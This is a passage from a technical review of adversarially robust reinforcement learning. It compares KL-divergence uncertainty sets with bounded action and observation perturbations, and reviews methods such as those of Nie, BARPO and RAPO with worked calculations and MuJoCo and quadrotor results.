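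Whether growth with $\sqrt K$ or with $K$ is more realistic depends on the cause of the errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the Q-value under the policy is $g\sigma\sqrt K$. The KL loss is always $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ times this, so it also grows with $\sqrt K$. A low battery weakens every motor at once, so the errors it causes don't cancel, and the resulting loss can grow in proportion to $K$. With unequal slopes and deviations, the KL loss is $\sqrt{2\epsilon\sum_ig_i^2\sigma_i^2}$ and the adversarial loss is $\eta\sum_i|g_i|$. If only one motor affects the Q-value, both losses are the same as for a one-motor robot.

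### When the two notions coincide

The calculation also shows that the KL adversary can be equivalent to an opponent that moves actions. If an opponent adds the same shift $d$ to every command the policy might draw, the shifted policy lies in the KL ball exactly when

$$\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\le\epsilon.$$

These shifts form an ellipsoid with half-axes $\sigma_i\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. For a linear Q-value, one of these shifts produces the worst distribution in the KL ball, so an adversary limited to the ellipsoid can lower the expected Q-value exactly as much as one that can choose any distribution in the ball.

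Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, use a box in place of the ellipsoid. Their operator is

$$(\tilde T^\pi Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{|\delta_i|\le\eta}\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big].$$

The operator is provably a contraction whose fixed point is the policy's value against the strongest opponent within the limit. Policy iteration with this operator also provably never lowers that value from one round to the next.

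The ellipsoid and the KL ball stop being equivalent when the Q-value is curved. Suppose the Q-value for a single motor falls off as $-ca^2/2$ on either side of the policy's mean. At $\epsilon=0.02$, the largest shift in the ellipsoid is $0.2\sigma$, which lowers the expected Q-value by $0.02c\sigma^2$. The KL adversary can widen the distribution, raising its variance by 31% and lowering the expected Q-value by $0.155c\sigma^2$, nearly eight times as much. The KL ball contains every shift in the ellipsoid, so its worst case is always at least as bad.

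An opponent is also stronger if it sees each command before shifting it, because it can push every command further from the peak. With a limit of $0.2\sigma$ on the shift, it lowers the value by $0.18c\sigma^2$. In the operator of Nie and colleagues, the opponent chooses one shift before the agent draws its action. However, their version for random policies looks for a separate shift for each sampled action when it updates the policy, so it trains against a stronger opponent than the theory describes.

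The two adversaries also differ on actions that the policy rarely or never takes. The half-axes of the ellipsoid shrink with $\sigma$, so the KL adversary, unlike a box of fixed size, loses its effect as the policy becomes deterministic. While the policy is still stochastic, however, the KL adversary can reach actions far outside the box. A Gaussian policy takes actions more than six standard deviations above its mean about once in a billion draws. At a radius of 0.1, the KL adversary can raise this to 0.7%, whereas an adversary that moves each action by $0.2\sigma$ raises it only to about three in a billion. A cliff that far from the mean therefore lowers the worst-case value much more under the KL ball.

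Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, avoid the dependence on the policy's own randomness by centring the adversary on a noise model. Their adversary shows the agent a false state $\tilde s$ in place of the true state $s$. Given a noise distribution $p(\tilde s\mid s)$, it minimises the expected Q-value plus $\kappa$ times its KL divergence from $p$. The solution has the familiar exponential form

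$$\nu(\tilde s\mid s)\ \propto\ p(\tilde s\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\kappa\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

When $p$ is uniform over a box, a very large $\kappa$ gives random noise. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the distributional adversary approaches the usual adversarial limit, where it picks the worst point in the box. With a Gaussian $p$, the same formula covers ordinary sensor noise. The adversary can't use observations outside the support of $p$, so the protection depends on a realistic noise model.

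### Opponents that have to learn

An optimal protagonist playing against an optimal adversary would be as robust as possible. But deep networks make the objective neither concave for the protagonist nor convex for the adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that this can make the equilibrium prohibitively hard to find.

Gradient training can fail even in a simple game. Suppose the agent chooses a number $x$, the opponent chooses $y$, and the agent's payoff is $xy$. At the equilibrium, both numbers are zero. If both players follow their gradients simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, they spiral away from the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 0.5% per step, or 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If we subtract 0.05 times the square of each player's own number from that player's payoff, they spiral inwards instead.

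The 2023 paper on bounded rationality similarly changes the game by rewarding both players for the entropy of their policies. Smirnova and colleagues relate their method to a regularised game, in which the KL divergence keeps the adversary's policy close to the agent's. In that game the adversary doesn't have to learn, because a formula gives its best response.

Evaluating an agent against an imperfect opponent can also overstate the agent's safety. Such an opponent does at most as much damage as the strongest one, so the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the worst-case return. In the running example at a KL radius of 0.1, the exact worst-case value is 7.43, but an opponent that raises the probability of the bad action only to 0.2 leaves a value of 8. The dual formula gives a lower bound instead, which is valid even for a poor choice of $\lambda$ if the Q-values are correct.

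When Tessler and colleagues gave the opponent more gradient steps than the agent, performance fell, although in theory the order of the updates makes no difference in the takeover model. They suggest that the agent had too few updates or that the opponent's extra updates drove training towards a poor solution.

Nie and colleagues train a second critic with their robust operator and search for the worst perturbation by gradient descent on that critic, rather than by training an opponent network. The search can stop at a local minimum, so its result is still an upper bound on the worst-case value. The policy maximises a weighted average of the ordinary and robust critics, with 40–60% of the weight on the ordinary one.

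They compared a version based on TD3, an algorithm with deterministic policies, with ordinary TD3 and the two models of Tessler and colleagues. They ran each method with at least ten random seeds. The table shows average returns, first without disturbances and then under the strongest of their attacks.

| Task | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues (better model) | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
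| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The method of Nie and colleagues did best in every comparison, but the strongest attack still removed 54% of its return on Ant and about three quarters on the other robots. Random perturbations within the same limit removed less than 9%. This fits the calculation above, since independent errors partly cancel, unlike those an opponent chooses.

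The low scores for the trained opponents conflict with the 2019 finding that such opponents improve performance even without disturbances. Tuning may explain part of the discrepancy. Tessler and colleagues chose their settings on Hopper, where the gap to TD3 is smallest, and had already warned that good settings might not transfer.

Much of the improvement came from how Nie and colleagues combine the two critics. When the critics' gradients conflict, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. Without this step, the return on HalfCheetah under the strongest attack was 2,954, almost the same as for ordinary TD3. The robust critic did help in a separate test with PPO on Hopper, where replacing it with an ordinary critic lowered the return under the strongest attack from 2,575 to 1,852.

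### False observations and sticky policies

Training against the strongest opponent can greatly reduce ordinary performance, even when optimality and robustness do not conflict in theory. Li, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, study opponents that alter the agent's observations only in ways that would not change the optimal action. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is also the most robust one.

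The assumption does not always hold. Nakanishi and colleagues describe a traveller who can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or take a longer route over a wide one. The narrow bridge is better when the traveller can see clearly, but the wide one is better in fog. On the narrow bridge, a small error in perceived position can change which step is correct, so optimality and robustness conflict.

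Li and colleagues find that performance suffers even where the two goals agree in theory. Compared with ordinary PPO, training against the strongest opponent lowered returns without attacks by 32% on Hopper and 72% on HalfCheetah. They attribute this to the strongest opponent sharply lowering the value of fragile policies. When these lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, gradient methods get stuck at the mediocre one. Even in a small example with two states and two actions, about a third of starting policies end up at such a "sticky" solution.

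In BARPO, the proposed remedy, the opponent looks for the false observation that most changes the agent's action distribution, as measured by KL divergence, rather than the one that minimises the agent's return. KL divergence is therefore the opponent's objective, and its only constraint is the size limit on the observation. Many changes in behaviour do little harm, so this opponent is usually weaker and leaves the landscape smoother. The full method also mixes in the ordinary training objective.

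Their theorem only partly supports this choice. It shows that when an opponent follows the gradient of the value and the KL divergence is small, the agent loses at least an amount proportional to the divergence. This is a lower bound on the loss, but inferring safety from a small divergence requires an upper bound. According to Nakanishi and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound in 2020.

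Li and colleagues trained 17 agents per method and reported the median agent. The table gives returns without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

| Task | PPO | Strongest opponent | Strongest opponent plus ordinary objective | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
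| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Mixing in the ordinary objective is enough to recover most or all of the lost performance. The weaker opponent then adds robustness, more than doubling the return under attack on HalfCheetah and Ant but raising it by only 19% on Hopper and 8% on Walker2d. The lowest return across the six attacks is an upper bound on the true worst case, as with any trained or searched-for attack, because another attack might do more damage.

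*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) weakens the opponent only where it would make the task impossible. A fixed limit on the opponent's strength can be harmless in open terrain but devastating on a bridge. Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge in ten steps and falls if the opponent takes control at any step. If the probability of a takeover is 0.1 at each step, the robot crosses only 35% of the time, however well it has learned. For it to cross 60% of the time, that probability would have to be lowered to 0.05.

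Their rule requires that a policy adapted to the attack can still recover a share $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and ordinary values. If an action has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-case value of 2, then at $\alpha=0.6$ the adapted policy must still be able to achieve at least 6.8. The agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case value exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in ordinary value. A detour with an ordinary value of 8 and a worst-case value of 6 raises the worst-case value by 4 and lowers the ordinary value by 2, so the agent takes it at $\alpha=0.6$, where the threshold is 3, but not at $\alpha=0.8$, where it is 8.

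In practice the optimal policy is unknown, so Schott and colleagues use a delayed copy of the current policy. A critic predicts its return for 40 attack sizes, and the algorithm finds the largest size that preserves the required share of return. It then draws the attack size at random, mostly below that limit. They tested this on HalfCheetah with attacks on observations, starting from a trained SAC agent. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked best, and 0.6 gave the top result. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size. Training with uniformly random sizes gave broader robustness, but the agent with $\alpha=0.6$ did better at every size and without an attack. The evidence so far is limited to one robot and three seeds per setting, with no attacks on the dynamics.

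### A dual formula over several simulators

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) combines a KL uncertainty set with methods from adversarial training. They argue that trained adversaries cause oscillations and leave blind spots because training tries only some of the possible disturbances. Their method, RAPO, uses the dual formula for a KL ball of transition models, and a network predicts the temperature in that formula for each state and action.

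The adversary re-weights next states predicted by several deterministic simulators, which differ in mass, friction and other physical parameters. It shifts probability towards states with low values, but putting all the weight on the lowest-valued state would exceed the KL budget. With ten equally likely samples, the worst one starts with a 10% chance, like the bad action in the running example, so at a radius of 0.1 it can get at most 26% of the weight.

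A second KL budget limits how far the simulators' sampling weights can move from their initial values. If $h_k$ is the average value of the next states in simulator $k$ and $w^0_k$ is its initial weight, the new weight is proportional to $w^0_ke^{-\beta h_k}$, with $\beta$ chosen to meet the budget. The agent therefore trains more often in simulators where it does badly, whereas ordinary domain randomisation samples all simulators at fixed rates.

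Kim and Sreenath's mixture of simulators addresses a weakness of the KL methods in the continuous-control experiments, where a KL ball around a single deterministic simulator contained only that simulator. The spread in outcomes now reflects physical differences between simulators. Kim and Sreenath write that robustness extends beyond the sampled environments, but a KL ball around a finite mixture only re-weights outcomes already in that mixture. Their method therefore can't account for physics that none of the simulators has, although they prove that the approximation approaches the full range of parameters as the number of simulators grows.

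The printed training loss for the temperature network is also wrong, because it rewards lowering the robust value, whereas the dual formula needs the temperature that maximises it. Every temperature gives a lower bound, so the error is conservative, but it could make the bound too low to be useful. The algorithm corrects the temperature by bisection before using it, so the network may mainly provide a starting point for that search.

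Kim and Sreenath trained policies on Walker2d with mass, inertia, friction and motor strength scaled between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values, then tested them between 0.5 and 1.5 times, using five seeds. RAPO performed similarly to PPO inside the training range and did best outside it. Removing either the temperature network or the re-weighting of simulators reduced robustness.

They also trained a quadrotor to carry a payload on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used payloads up to 0.25 kg and cables up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg payload and a 1 m cable, with disturbances up to twice as strong.

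| Method | Error in familiar conditions (cm) | Error in the harder test (cm) | Crashes in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomised physics | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on the worst simulators | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Trained opponent, as in Pinto and colleagues | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

The errors exclude crashed flights, so they understate RAPO's advantage. The absence of crashes is less certain, because with the 20 test episodes the paper reports, the true crash rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Crash rates of 12% and 16% are impossible with 20 episodes, so the total may have been larger, perhaps 20 for each of several seeds. The heavier payload lies outside the training range, so the result is evidence of good generalisation but is not covered by the KL guarantee.

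### The case for each in exploration

A limit on individual perturbations suits a known physical fault. If a manufacturer specifies that each motor may be off by 5%, a box constraint expresses this directly, applies to deterministic policies and requires no probabilities. The limit should stay fixed, because more experience will not make the motors more accurate. A KL radius suits uncertainty from limited data, because it can shrink as data accumulate. It also does not assume that every error is as large and harmful as possible at every step.

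During training, an agent can compute a KL worst case from stored data without taking any bad actions, whereas a trained opponent usually has to disturb the agent as it acts. The opponent is therefore better suited to a simulator. If failures in the simulator are harmless, the opponent can expose weaknesses that a KL ball around the agent's own policy would not reveal.

An agent can also guard against both kinds of uncertainty at once. For a linear Q-value, the two penalties add up to $g\sigma\sqrt{2\epsilon K}+\eta gK$. With 17 motors, $g=1$, $\sigma=0.3$ and $\eta=0.05$, the total is 1.40 at a KL radius of 0.1 and falls to 0.91 when the radius shrinks to 0.001. The penalty for motor error makes up 0.85 of both totals and does not shrink with more training.
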